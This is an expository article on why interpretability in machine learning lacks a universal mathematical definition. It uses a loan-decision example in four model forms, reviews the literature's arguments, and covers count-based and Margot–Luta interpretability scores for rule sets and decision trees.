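# Why model interpretability has no universal mathematical definition, and how it is measured for particular kinds of model

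## What interpretability means and what a mathematical definition would have to do

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand a model. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes a description of a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a risk estimate or a yes-or-no decision. Researchers have standard formulas for how often those outputs are right, but no accepted formula for how understandable the model is. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) still describe the formal conditions for an "interpretable" model as an open question.

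People want interpretable models partly because good accuracy can hide a dangerous mistake. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, retell the case of a model fitted to data on 14,199 patients to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given these patients low priority. The researchers caught the problem because the model's form let them plot the effect of each input separately.

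Why ask for a mathematical definition, when people can simply look at a model and see? Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point to fairness and privacy, where formal criteria opened the way to a good deal of rigorous research. A formula would also be useful in training. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt a general recipe in which the computer looks for the model *f* that minimises

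average error of *f* + C × interpretability penalty of *f*

where the number C sets how much accuracy to give up for clarity. Everything hangs on the penalty, and the recipe leaves it blank.

### One loan decision in four forms

Suppose a bank uses three facts about an applicant to decide whether to make a small loan. Let *m* be the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past two years. Let *d* be the applicant's debt payments as a percentage of income, in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Let *t* be 1 if the applicant has held the same job for two years or more, and 0 otherwise.

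The bank could write its policy as a rule list, which a clerk reads from the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

- If *m* is 3 or more, reject.
- Otherwise, if *d* is above 40 and *t* is 0, reject.
- Otherwise, approve.

A decision tree arranges the same conditions in a branching chart. It first tests whether *m* is 3 or more, and rejects if so. If not, it tests whether *d* is above 40, and approves if it isn't. If *d* is above 40, the tree rejects when *t* is 0 and approves otherwise.

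A linear score adds up points instead: score = 100 − 20*m* − *d* + 30*t*, with approval at 50 or above. Real lenders score applicants in much the same way. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO's technical report gave interpretability as a reason for this choice.

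Last, a small neural network, which passes the inputs through intermediate quantities called hidden nodes:

- *a* = the larger of 0 and 0.37*m* − 0.74
- *b* = the larger of 0 and 0.013*d* − 0.78*t* − 0.52
- Reject if 2.1*a* + 0.9*b* is above 0.

One applicant has one missed payment, debt payments at 45 percent of income and one year in her job. The second rule on the list rejects her, and the tree rejects her at its third question. Her linear score is 100 − 20 − 45 = 35, which is also a rejection. In the network, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.065, so the total is above zero and the network rejects her too.

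These four forms represent four model classes, meaning families of models that share a form. The rule list, the tree and the network give the same answer for every possible applicant, yet most people would call the rule list easier to understand, which makes the example awkward for anyone who wants a formula for interpretability. Dividing the first line of the network by 0.37 shows that *a* is positive only when *m* is above 2. Dividing the second by 0.013 shows that *b* is positive only when *d* is above 40 + 60*t*, and since *d* never passes 100, that requires *t* to be 0. Networks in real use can have billions of weights, and no reader can work out what they do by division. The linear score is a different function from the other three. An applicant with no missed payments, a debt figure of 45 and a new job scores 55 and gets a loan that the rules refuse, and no other choice of weights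 would remove every such mismatch.

### The model itself, and explanations added afterwards

Someone who reads the rule list is reading the model itself. With large networks, researchers often leave the model as it is and explain its outputs separately, for example by listing the inputs that mattered most or by fitting a simpler "surrogate" model to imitate the network. Lipton uses "transparency" for an understanding of how a model works and "*post-hoc* interpretability" for what these separate explanations provide.

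An explanation added to a model can be clear but wrong. Suppose the bank ran the network and told its customers, "We refuse people whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income." That statement is easy to understand, but it is false for every applicant with a steady job and few missed payments. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) makes the general point that a simplified explanation is easier to grasp but may mislead because it is unfaithful to the model. According to *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), anyone who relies on a surrogate has to establish two correspondences instead of one. A definition that rates explanations, unlike one that rates the model directly, therefore needs some test of faithfulness.

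People also differ in how much of the model they need to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate global understanding, which covers the patterns in a model as a whole, from local understanding, which covers the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. The applicant above needs to know that her debt figure was above 40 while her job was new, and that at 40 she would have got the loan. She can ignore the rule about three missed payments, but an auditor looking for discrimination has to consider every rule. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to recompute the score to check it, and to ask whether it would have changed if the client had been of another race or sex.

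Simulatability, the most concrete idea in this literature, is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. Researchers differ on how strict the standard should be. Lipton asks whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Murdoch and colleagues also require that the intended reader can simulate the whole decision process in their head, and they admit that few models qualify. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, require only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, by any method. The loan network meets Lipton's standard because a person could work through it with a pencil in a few minutes, but hardly anyone would do the calculations in their head, as Murdoch and colleagues require.

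Lipton also separated simulatability into two quantities, the size of the whole model and the work needed for one output. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,024 endings, but any one applicant answers only ten questions. The work can also vary between inputs to the same model. Friedler and colleagues show a tree in which one input reaches its answer at a depth of 5 and another at a depth of 10.

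### Informal definitions, and where they part

Doshi-Velez and Kim, starting from a dictionary entry, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results".

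All of these definitions give the same result for the bank's rule list, but they differ on harder cases, beginning with neural networks in general. Laub and colleagues observe that the general operation of a network is well understood and easy to explain, yet most people call networks black boxes because what the networks have learned is so complex. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, two reasonable people can reach opposite verdicts on whether the same network is interpretable.

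A person can also understand the cause of a model's results without being able to predict them. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, gives the example of scientific models. A few equations determine everything such a model predicts, and an expert can understand those equations, so the model does well by Miller's definition. It fails by the definition of Kim and colleagues, because computing its predictions may take millions of operations, too many for an expert to do unaided. Allowing the expert a computer would make every neural network interpretable, since a user could run an identical copy of the network and predict its results perfectly. Scorzato grants that the definition worked in image recognition, where Kim and colleagues introduced it, because everyone there understood the user's tool to be human eyesight. The definition could be made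 to work elsewhere by stating the tools and time allowed, such as a pencil and ten minutes, but whether a model counted as interpretable would then depend on the user's equipment as well as on the model.

Conversely, someone can predict decisions well while misunderstanding the reasons for them. For example, nearly all of the bank's applicants with three missed payments might also have debts above 40 percent, and few people with such debts might have held a job for long. A clerk who has watched a thousand decisions could then predict almost all of them from the debt figure alone, but be mistaken about why people with three missed payments are refused.

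Even "cause" has more than one reading. Scorzato takes the causes of a prediction to be the complete set of the model's assumptions, because the prediction can't be reproduced from anything less. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes and want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An explanation for the rejected applicant would have to include the full policy under Scorzato's reading, but could be a single sentence under Miller's.

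### What a universal definition would have to supply

A mathematical definition of interpretability has to specify what goes into its formula. The model must, but the loan example shows that "the model" can mean either its decisions or its written form. If the formula depends only on which applicants get loans, it must give the rule list, the tree and the network the same rating. If it depends on the written form, rewriting the model can change the rating even when every decision stays the same. Friedler and colleagues met this problem when they presented a network to lay people. They broke it into arithmetic steps, with one page per layer, and they caution that their results concern the models together with those representations.

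A mathematical definition of interpretability could depend on the data as well as the model. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) leave the data out. They treat interpretability as a matter of a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. (They reserve "explainability" for the link between a model and existing scientific knowledge, whereas Miller treats the two words as synonyms.) One argument for including the data is that a reader who knows it may have less to understand. For example, if no applicant ever misses three payments, the first rule on the bank's list never applies.

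Interpretability also depends on the reader and the purpose. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a doctor diagnosing one patient wants different information than an engineer does when checking an image classifier for racial bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the time available matters, since a bedside decision allows seconds or minutes, while a scientist may have days.

The informal definitions also differ on what the formula should return. Kim and colleagues give a condition that a method either meets or doesn't. Miller treats interpretability as a degree. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* offers a ranking, in which one model is more interpretable than another if a person finds its decisions easier to comprehend. A yes-or-no answer needs a cut-off, while a ranking can leave some pairs of models unranked. A single number is the most demanding output because it compares every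 pair, so the formula has to put different kinds of parts on one scale. The bank's rule list has three conditions, its linear score has three weights and a constant, and its network has seven numbers. These counts don't determine how many weights are as hard to understand as one condition.

Whatever its output, a definition has to agree with the cases that nobody disputes. Murdoch and colleagues describe a list of seven if-then statements, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts the risk of stroke. A definition must count this list as interpretable, but not a single rule with a thousand conditions, which no human could meaningfully process. It also cannot approve whole classes of model, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. And it must not count every model as interpretable, or none; Scorzato's choice between allowing and forbidding computers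 leads to one or the other of these results.

Proposed definitions differ most in whether they refer to a reader and how many classes of model they cover. A universal definition is a formula that rates or ranks any model of any class without reference to a particular reader or purpose. Scorzato proposes one that defines interpretability as the inverse of a model's "epistemic complexity", which is roughly how much one must write down to state all the model's assumptions. The terms must be tied to measurable quantities so that a clever choice of language can't make the statement trivially short. A user-relative definition also applies to any model but needs a description of the reader as an input. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, for example, defines interpretability for an entity *h* with a given vocabulary and limited capacity to compute. A class-specific score covers only one kind of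 model. Counting conditions can rank two rule lists, for instance, but doesn't apply to a linear score. Laub and colleagues restrict their definition by use rather than by class. They define an insurance pricing model as interpretable if it meets a fixed set of requirements, such as an exact description of how each rating factor affects the output, and a suitably built neural network can meet them.

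Researchers hold four views about what is possible. Some think no universal definition will ever exist; *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 textbook by Murphy to that effect and disagrees with it. Some score models only within one class. Some offer general definitions, which may or may not include a reader as an input. Others hold that only tests with people can show how interpretable a model is. The four groups disagree about whether one scale can rank models of different classes and whether computed scores predict what people understand.

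## The case that no universal definition is possible

The bluntest statement of this view comes from a textbook, Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023). *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) attributes to it the position that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Murphy may not have written the chapter on interpretability alone. The acknowledgements on the book's website list Doshi-Velez and Been Kim among those who helped write sections and chapters. They don't match names to chapters, but Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, so they probably helped with this one.

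Much of the chapter concerns measurement. According to the contents list reproduced in *ADVANCED Topics in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2025), it covers both computing whether a method has certain desired properties and running user studies to see whether the method helps someone perform a task. One section title describes the properties as "the abstraction between context and method". This suggests an approach in which researchers identify the properties a given use requires and check for those, without needing a formula for interpretability itself.

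Barbiero and colleagues link the position to the observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reject the position and build a reader into their own definition. Molnar's textbook is more cautious about the future. One version of its chapter *Interpretability* states that no mathematical definition exists, while another says only that a definition is difficult to give. Researchers have offered several arguments for "never will be", but most of them rule out less than Murphy's sentence does.

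### Lipton's critique

Lipton noted in 2016 that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a meaning nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". After a review of the literature, the second seemed more likely to Lipton, as different papers used the term for different ideas.

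The main test case was the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. This belief is partly right, because each weight in the bank's linear score has a plain meaning, such as 20 points off for a missed payment, whereas a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight in a large network. But a linear score with thousands of inputs is too long for anyone to work through, and few readers could understand it as a whole.

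The weights also depend on which inputs the modeller chose to include. Suppose the bank adds a fourth input, *l*, for late payments, and in its records *l* always equals *m*, the number of missed payments. Then each past applicant gets the same score whether the model uses −20*m*, −10*m* − 10*l* or +10*m* − 30*l*. Someone who read the last version would conclude that missing a payment helps. Lipton also objects that linear models often need engineered inputs to match the accuracy of more complex models, and those inputs may be hard to understand.

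In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) accepts that the weights are fragile but treats this as a separate problem. A person who reads +10*m* − 30*l* can know exactly what the model does, and is mistaken only if they take the weights to be facts about borrowers. The distinction is sound, although many people read a model because they want to learn about the world.

Lipton's critique shows that "interpretability" covers several quantities, and that linear models are not more interpretable than neural networks in every sense. It doesn't show that the individual quantities can't be defined. A computer can count two that Lipton himself proposed, the size of a model and the work needed to produce one output.

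### Different readers, purposes and domains

Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, notes that readers vary in data literacy, and compares judging a model's interpretability with judging a data visualisation. A chart with logarithmic axes, for instance, is clear to a physicist but misleading to someone who has never seen one.

Barbiero and colleagues give a formal example of a model that takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns a high probability only when exactly one of them is "yes". A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this model, because if each input raises the score by itself, the two together must raise it further. A researcher who can also use a correction that starts above a threshold can represent the model exactly.

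The same reader can rank two models in opposite orders for different purposes. Suppose a loan officer wants to know how one more missed payment would affect an applicant's result. With the linear score, it takes off 20 points for every applicant. With the rule list, the officer has to check whether the extra missed payment brings the total to three, and whether the second rule would have rejected the applicant anyway. But the rule list is easier to use when the officer has to explain a rejection to a customer, because the officer can cite one rule instead of a sum of three terms.

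These examples nearly prove that no universal definition is possible. If model A is clearer than model B for one reader or purpose, and B is clearer than A for another, no single ranking can agree with both. But this rules out only a ranking that covers every pair of models and doesn't take the reader or the purpose into account. A researcher could add those as inputs, or average over a stated population of readers. Another option is to rank only the pairs on which all readers agree, such as a list of three rules and the same list with a thousand more. That ranking would not depend on a particular reader, but it might leave most pairs of models unranked.

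Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, draws a stronger conclusion: "Interpretability is a domain-specific notion, so there cannot be an all-purpose definition." Rudin adds that an interpretable model is usually restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. One such restriction is monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. In all four of the bank's models, another missed payment can never turn a rejection into an approval. A model of drug dosing needs a different restriction, because both too little and too much of a drug can harm patients.

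The restrictions also vary with the class of model, so researchers have to work them out for each class. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) list ten technical challenges for the field, and the first three concern sparse logical models (such as decision trees), scoring systems, and generalized additive models.

Still, being "domain-specific" does not rule out an "all-purpose definition". The safe dose of a drug differs from patient to patient, but a pharmacologist can write one formula with the patient's weight as an input. Rudin's description of interpretable models similarly leaves the user and the domain's known structure to be specified, and it excludes any formula that omits them.

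### Written form and the meaning of the inputs

The bank's rule list and network showed that a single function can have an easy form and a difficult one. Räz describes a subtler case, from a method called multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which builds a model by adding up bent lines and products of bent lines. Write (*x*)₊ for the larger of *x* and 0, so that (*d* − 40)₊ stays at 0 until *d* reaches 40 and then climbs. A MARS model of an applicant's risk might look like this:

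risk = 5 + 0.2(*d* − 40)₊ + 0.1(*m* − 1)₊(*d* − 40)₊ + 3(*m* − 1)₊ − 0.1(*d* − 60)₊ + 2(*m* − 3)₊

Few readers would get much from that line. Now group the terms by the inputs they contain:

risk = 5 + [3(*m* − 1)₊ + 2(*m* − 3)₊] + [0.2(*d* − 40)₊ − 0.1(*d* − 60)₊] + 0.1(*m* − 1)₊(*d* − 40)₊

The first bracket depends only on missed payments and the second only on debt, so a reader can plot each as a curve. The last term shows that the two problems make each other worse. Job tenure doesn't appear. Both lines give a risk of 11 for an applicant with two missed payments and a debt figure of 50.

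This example is a problem for many structural scores, which are numbers computed from the model alone, such as a count of rules, conditions or weights. Both lines have the same terms and weights, so they get the same count. A definition based only on the function would fail too. Rating each function by its clearest possible form would give the bank's network the same rating as the rule list, which is little help to someone who has the network and can't find the rules. No algorithm can find the shortest equivalent of every program, either. A definition based on the written form avoids the difficulty, provided it depends on grouping as well as length.

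A model can also be clear in form but meaningless to its reader. The forum post *Interpretability in ML* gives the example of a decision tree only three levels deep that splits on the brightness of individual pixels. Anyone can follow the branches, but the splits make no sense. Barbiero and colleagues likewise count trees and additive models as uninterpretable when their inputs are single pixels.

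The same thing can happen with the bank's network, which ends by testing whether 2.1*a* + 0.9*b* is above 0. If *a* and *b* were given as inputs, that test would be a linear model with two weights, fewer than the bank's linear score has. All the difficulty would then be in the inputs, and counting weights doesn't measure that.

Another post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, questions causal diagrams' reputation for being interpretable. Its example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand, but replacing its five labels with *x*₁ to *x*₅ removes most of what the reader understood while leaving the mathematics unchanged.

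Any score computed from a model's form alone therefore fails when the inputs are opaque. A definition that includes the reader's vocabulary can avoid this problem by requiring the model's inputs to be things the reader has words for.

### Räz on linear models and decision trees

Much of the debate concerns neural networks. Räz instead examines models that nearly everyone calls interpretable, and asks whether even these have something in common. He considers only "functional interpretability", how well someone understands the function that a finished model computes. He leaves for other work the questions of how the computer fitted the model and whether the model is true of the world.

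This approach faces an objection from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, she argues that calling AI interpretable when people can understand it is unhelpful, because "understandable" has no definition either. Räz borrows two tests of understanding from the philosophy of science. People understand a model to the extent that they can manipulate it and work out what would happen if an input changed, or that they can anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. Other people can teach and check these abilities, so they are more than a feeling of understanding.

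Linear models do well on both tests. Each weight gives the strength of one input's effect, and the effects add up. With one or two inputs, the function is a line or plane that a person can draw. A given change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, so someone who has seen what a missed payment does to one applicant's score knows what it does to every applicant's.

People understand a decision tree differently, by learning how its branches divide all possible cases into regions and then looking up the output for each region. Every case in a region gets the same output, and the reader can't infer one region's output from another's. In the bank's tree, a third missed payment can turn an approval into a rejection, even though the first changes nothing. A tree can grow large enough to fit any finite set of data perfectly, but nobody can follow a tree that large, so only small trees are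 interpretable.

Räz considers whether linearity, smoothness, continuity or monotonicity could unite linear models and trees, but small trees can lack all four properties. The only functions in both classes are constants, such as a policy of approving everyone. Constants are as interpretable as a model can be, but they are no use as a basis for a general definition. Räz concludes that linear models and trees represent two different "paradigms" of interpretability, in which people understand a linear model through the form of its function and a tree through the form of its divisions.

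More general models keep some of these advantages. A generalized additive model replaces each straight line in a linear model with a curve, but still adds up the contributions of separate inputs, so a reader can plot the curves one at a time. MARS allows inputs to interact but keeps the pieces simple. People interpret both kinds of model by reading the formula to see how the model breaks into parts, then plotting or reasoning about each part.

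From these cases Räz extracts four dimensions that affect interpretability:

- **Number of inputs.** More inputs make a model harder to understand.
- **Size of the model.** A linear model with few non-zero weights, or a tree with few splits, is easier than a large one.
- **Curvature in single inputs.** An arbitrary smooth curve is harder than a few straight segments.
- **Interactions.** A model is harder when the effect of one input depends on several others, or depends on them in a complicated way.

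Deep networks do badly on all four dimensions. Closer comparisons are harder, because the dimensions trade off against one another. For example, anyone can follow the bank's tree, even though three of its inputs interact, since whether a high debt figure matters depends on both job tenure and missed payments. People can follow complex interactions in a tree because each one is a chain of yes-or-no questions. The tree would therefore fail a definition that allowed no more than two inputs to interact, on the grounds that people can still plot two inputs together.

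### Desired properties with no common unit

Räz's four dimensions belong to a much longer list. Barbiero and colleagues observe that the literature has collected properties such as modularity (whether a model splits into parts that make sense separately), simplicity, stability and completeness. Combining these properties into a single number for interpretability would require deciding how much of one offsets a lack of another.

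MARS uses such an exchange rate. It chooses among models of different sizes by a criterion that weighs error against simplicity, and it measures simplicity as a sum of two parts. One part comes from the use of many variables, as in a linear model, and the other from the use of many splits, as in a tree. Räz reports that no theory determines how to balance the two parts. Modellers choose the balance for practical reasons, such as accuracy.

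The weights given to variables and splits can determine which model counts as simpler. Suppose model A uses two variables and six splits, and model B uses five variables and two splits. If variables and splits count equally, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so B is simpler. If a variable counts double, A scores 10 and B scores 12, so A is simpler. Nothing in either model determines which weighting is correct.

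This argument counts against defining interpretability as a single number, or at least against the claim that one set of weights is right for everybody. It does not rule out a more modest definition, in which one model is more interpretable than another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Predictive performance is similar. Researchers measure it with accuracy, precision, recall and many other exact formulas, which can rank the same two models differently. Nobody concludes from this that performance cannot be defined mathematically.

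Räz similarly doubts that anyone can assign models a single, consistent degree of interpretability. He expects a yes-or-no definition to be harder still, since it would also need a principled cut-off. But he rejects Lipton's suggestion that the term is ill-defined. For a generalized additive model, one can state exactly what a reader understands: which inputs contribute, that each contributes independently of the others, and what shape each contribution has. Comparable statements are possible for linear models, small trees and MARS. In a later chapter, Räz describes this as a middle course between a single notion of interpretability and an unlimited number of them.

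The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Räz examines four kinds of model, all of which predict continuous quantities. He relies on textbooks and researchers' judgement for the claim that these models are interpretable, and does not test whether people understand them. He argues that one common definition is unlikely because the candidates he tried failed, but somebody may yet propose a better one.

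### Proof, computability and the missing theorem

Räz compares interpretability with mathematical proof to show that different methods can coexist with clear standards. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Logicians also define a formal proof as a series of statements that each follow from axioms or earlier statements by fixed rules, and this definition covers every method. The comparison may therefore support more than Räz intends, since using different methods doesn't rule out a common definition of what they achieve.

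None of the arguments above is an impossibility theorem, which would list requirements that any acceptable definition must meet and prove that no formula can meet them all. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved such a theorem for clustering, the machine learning task of sorting data into groups. He listed three plausible requirements and proved that no clustering method satisfies all three. For interpretability, if two readers disagree about which of two models is more interpretable, no single ranking can match both judgments. This simple proof rules out only definitions that must rank every pair of models and do not take the reader as an input.

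The history of computability shows that an informal idea about human abilities can acquire a universal definition. In the early 1930s mathematicians had a rough notion of a function that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, proposed one based on systems of equations. Alan Turing proposed one based on a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions looked different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they define the same functions. No proof can establish that a formal definition matches an informal idea, but the agreement was strong evidence that these definitions did, and computer scientists now treat the matter as settled.

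Turing based his definition of computability on a human clerk with pencil and paper who can take in only a few symbols at a time, and argued that a machine could copy every step. Clerks vary in speed and patience, but Turing could ignore this because, with unlimited time and paper, they could all calculate the same functions. A definition of interpretability has to keep the limits on time and paper, because they make some models harder to understand than others. Without them, a reader could simulate any network, and every model would count as interpretable.

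Computability is also yes-or-no, whereas interpretability comes in degrees. The exact number of steps in a calculation depends on the machine, so computer scientists' definitions of how much work a calculation takes agree only on broader categories. Definitions of interpretability might likewise agree only on large differences. So far, interpretability lacks the kind of evidence that settled the definition of computability, because the formal rankings for different model classes disagree with one another.

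## Scores for rule sets and decision trees

Some researchers score one class of model at a time instead of using a universal definition. All rule sets consist of rules and conditions, so comparing them doesn't require deciding how many weights are as hard to read as one condition. Decision trees can be included in the same comparison because each path from root to leaf is a rule that returns the leaf's output if every condition on the path holds.

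### Counting rules, conditions and leaves

The simplest scores are counts. For a tree, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the total number of nodes, the number of leaves (end nodes) and the depth. The number of leaves is the number of rules a reader can extract from the tree. The depth is the number of questions on the longest path, which is the most anyone has to check for one prediction. Lipton distinguished the size of a model, which corresponds to the number of leaves, from the work needed for one output, which corresponds to the depth.

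The bank's tree has four leaves and a depth of 3. Written out as rules, it becomes:

- If *m* is 3 or more, reject.
- If *m* is below 3 and *d* is 40 or below, approve.
- If *m* is below 3, *d* is above 40 and *t* is 0, reject.
- If *m* is below 3, *d* is above 40 and *t* is 1, approve.

That makes nine conditions, but the bank's rule list makes the same decisions with three. Much of the gap comes from notation. A clerk who reaches the second rule on the list already knows that *m* is below 3, so the word "otherwise" replaces a condition that the tree's rules repeat. Anyone who compares trees with ordered lists needs a convention for counting these implied conditions.

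Counting conditions per rule is not enough, because a long list of rules makes a model hard to understand even if each rule is easy to read, as *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) points out. One remedy is to multiply the number of rules by the average number of conditions in each. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) reports this total for several algorithms, averaged over ten data sets. It was 31 for RIPPER, which learns rules directly, and 229 and 1,069 for CART and C4.5, two standard algorithms for building trees. Some of RIPPER's advantage may be the same saving in notation, since its rules form an ordered list, but CART and C4.5 differ more than fourfold even though both build trees.

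Researchers also use counts as limits. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, say a manageable rule set has at most 15 to 20 rules, so that people can check it by hand for bias. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) allows up to 25. A single tree with five levels of questions can have 32 leaves, and so 32 rules, which exceeds both limits. These limits are judgements about how many rules readers can manage, and only experiments can show whether shorter rule sets are easier to understand.

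Even within this family of models, the same policy can be short as a set of rules and very long as a tree. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, a tree of depth *L* converts to at most 2^(*L*−1) rules of *L* conditions each. A tree of depth 4 therefore gives at most eight rules of four conditions. Converting rules into a tree can make the policy much longer. Suppose a bank has ten pairs of conditions, with no condition in more than one pair, and rejects anyone who meets both conditions in any pair. That policy takes ten rules and 20 conditions. A tree that checked the pairs in turn would have 2,047 leaves, because an applicant can miss either the first or the second condition in a pair, and the tree would have to repeat all the remaining questions in both cases.

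### Redundant conditions and overlapping rules

A count of conditions can include redundant ones. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), a path in a decision tree can contain any number of them. In the bank's tree, the path to the rejected applicant's result has three conditions, but the first, that *m* is below 3, is redundant, because the bank would also have rejected her with three missed payments. The length of the path therefore overstates how much she needs to know. Removing redundant conditions is harder for an ordered list of rules, where finding an explanation without any is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

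Counts also leave out how the rules combine. The bank's clerk stops at the first rule that applies, but in many rule sets several rules apply to the same case and the computer adds or averages their outputs. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that selects rules from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees with combined outputs. Given records of 887 Titanic passengers, the algorithm produced seven rules for predicting who survived. Each rule gives one survival rate if its conditions hold and another if they don't, and the prediction is the average of the seven rates.

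For a woman travelling third class on a fare below £10.50, without parents or children aboard, the seven rules give 74, 24, 25, 20, 35, 64 and 72 percent, which average to a prediction of 45 percent. Each rule is easy to read, but none gives a figure close to that prediction. The list also has fewer than seven distinct tests, because two of the rules test only whether the passenger is male.

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines SIRUS and two similar methods on five data sets and describes three patterns that make a prediction hard to trace. Rules about the same inputs can apply together and push the prediction in opposite directions. Rules with different thresholds for the same input can nest inside one another, so that their contributions add up without a clear boundary. Many rules can also apply to one case, which gives the reader more to keep track of. Two rule sets of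 the same size can differ in all three ways.

### Margot and Luta's score

Bénard and colleagues argue that a model people read directly must at least be simple, stable and predictive to count as interpretable. Margot and Luta (2021) turn these three requirements into a numerical score in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-Based Algorithms*.

**Predictivity** compares the model with a trivial baseline, such as one that predicts the average for every case:

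predictivity = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

If the baseline has an error of 50 and the model has an error of 20, predictivity is 0.6. A model no better than the baseline gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

**Stability** measures whether an algorithm finds similar rules when it learns from different data. The researcher runs it on two independent samples from the same source and compares the two rule sets with a formula called the Dice-Sørensen index:

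stability = 2 × number of shared rules ÷ total number of rules in both sets

If one sample gives five rules, the other gives seven, and three appear in both, stability is 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 7) = 0.5.

When inputs are continuous, an algorithm can place a threshold almost anywhere, so exact matches are rare. One sample might give the rule "reject if *d* is above 41" and the other "reject if *d* is above 42". Margot and Luta therefore divide each input's range into bins and treat thresholds in the same bin as equal. As a result, two close thresholds may not match, while two that are further apart do. If one bin for *d* ends at 40 and the next runs from 40 to 50, thresholds of 41 and 49 match, but 39 and 41 don't. Wider bins produce more matches, so the researcher's choice of bins affects the stability score.

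**Simplicity** starts from a model's length, which is the total number of conditions in all its rules:

simplicity = shortest length in the comparison ÷ model's length

The shortest model gets 1, and a model four times as long gets 0.25.

The final score is a weighted sum of the three parts, with weights that add up to 1. Margot and Luta give each part a weight of one third in their published totals.

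### Results on nine data sets

Margot and Luta compared five algorithms on six data sets where the task is to predict a quantity: ozone levels from weather measurements, the performance of computers, the fuel consumption of cars, house prices in Boston, students' final grades, and the age of abalone, a shellfish. One algorithm was a regression tree, meaning a decision tree that predicts numbers. RuleFit and Node Harvest extract rules from large collections of trees and combine them with weights. The fourth, a covering algorithm, came from Margot's own earlier research, and the fifth was SIRUS. The final scores were:

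| Data set | SIRUS | Regression tree | Node Harvest | Covering algorithm | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Computers | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Cars | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Boston | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Students | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

SIRUS came first every time and RuleFit came last, even though RuleFit predicted best on five of the six data sets. RuleFit's simplicity never rose above 0.05, and its stability ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

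The success of SIRUS is less informative than it looks because Bénard and colleagues designed it to be simple, stable and predictive, which are the qualities the score adds up. SIRUS also restricts its thresholds to a small set of points in each input's range, typically about ten, which makes two samples more likely to give identical rules. The table is good evidence that SIRUS meets its designers' aims, but it contains no evidence about the people who read the rules.

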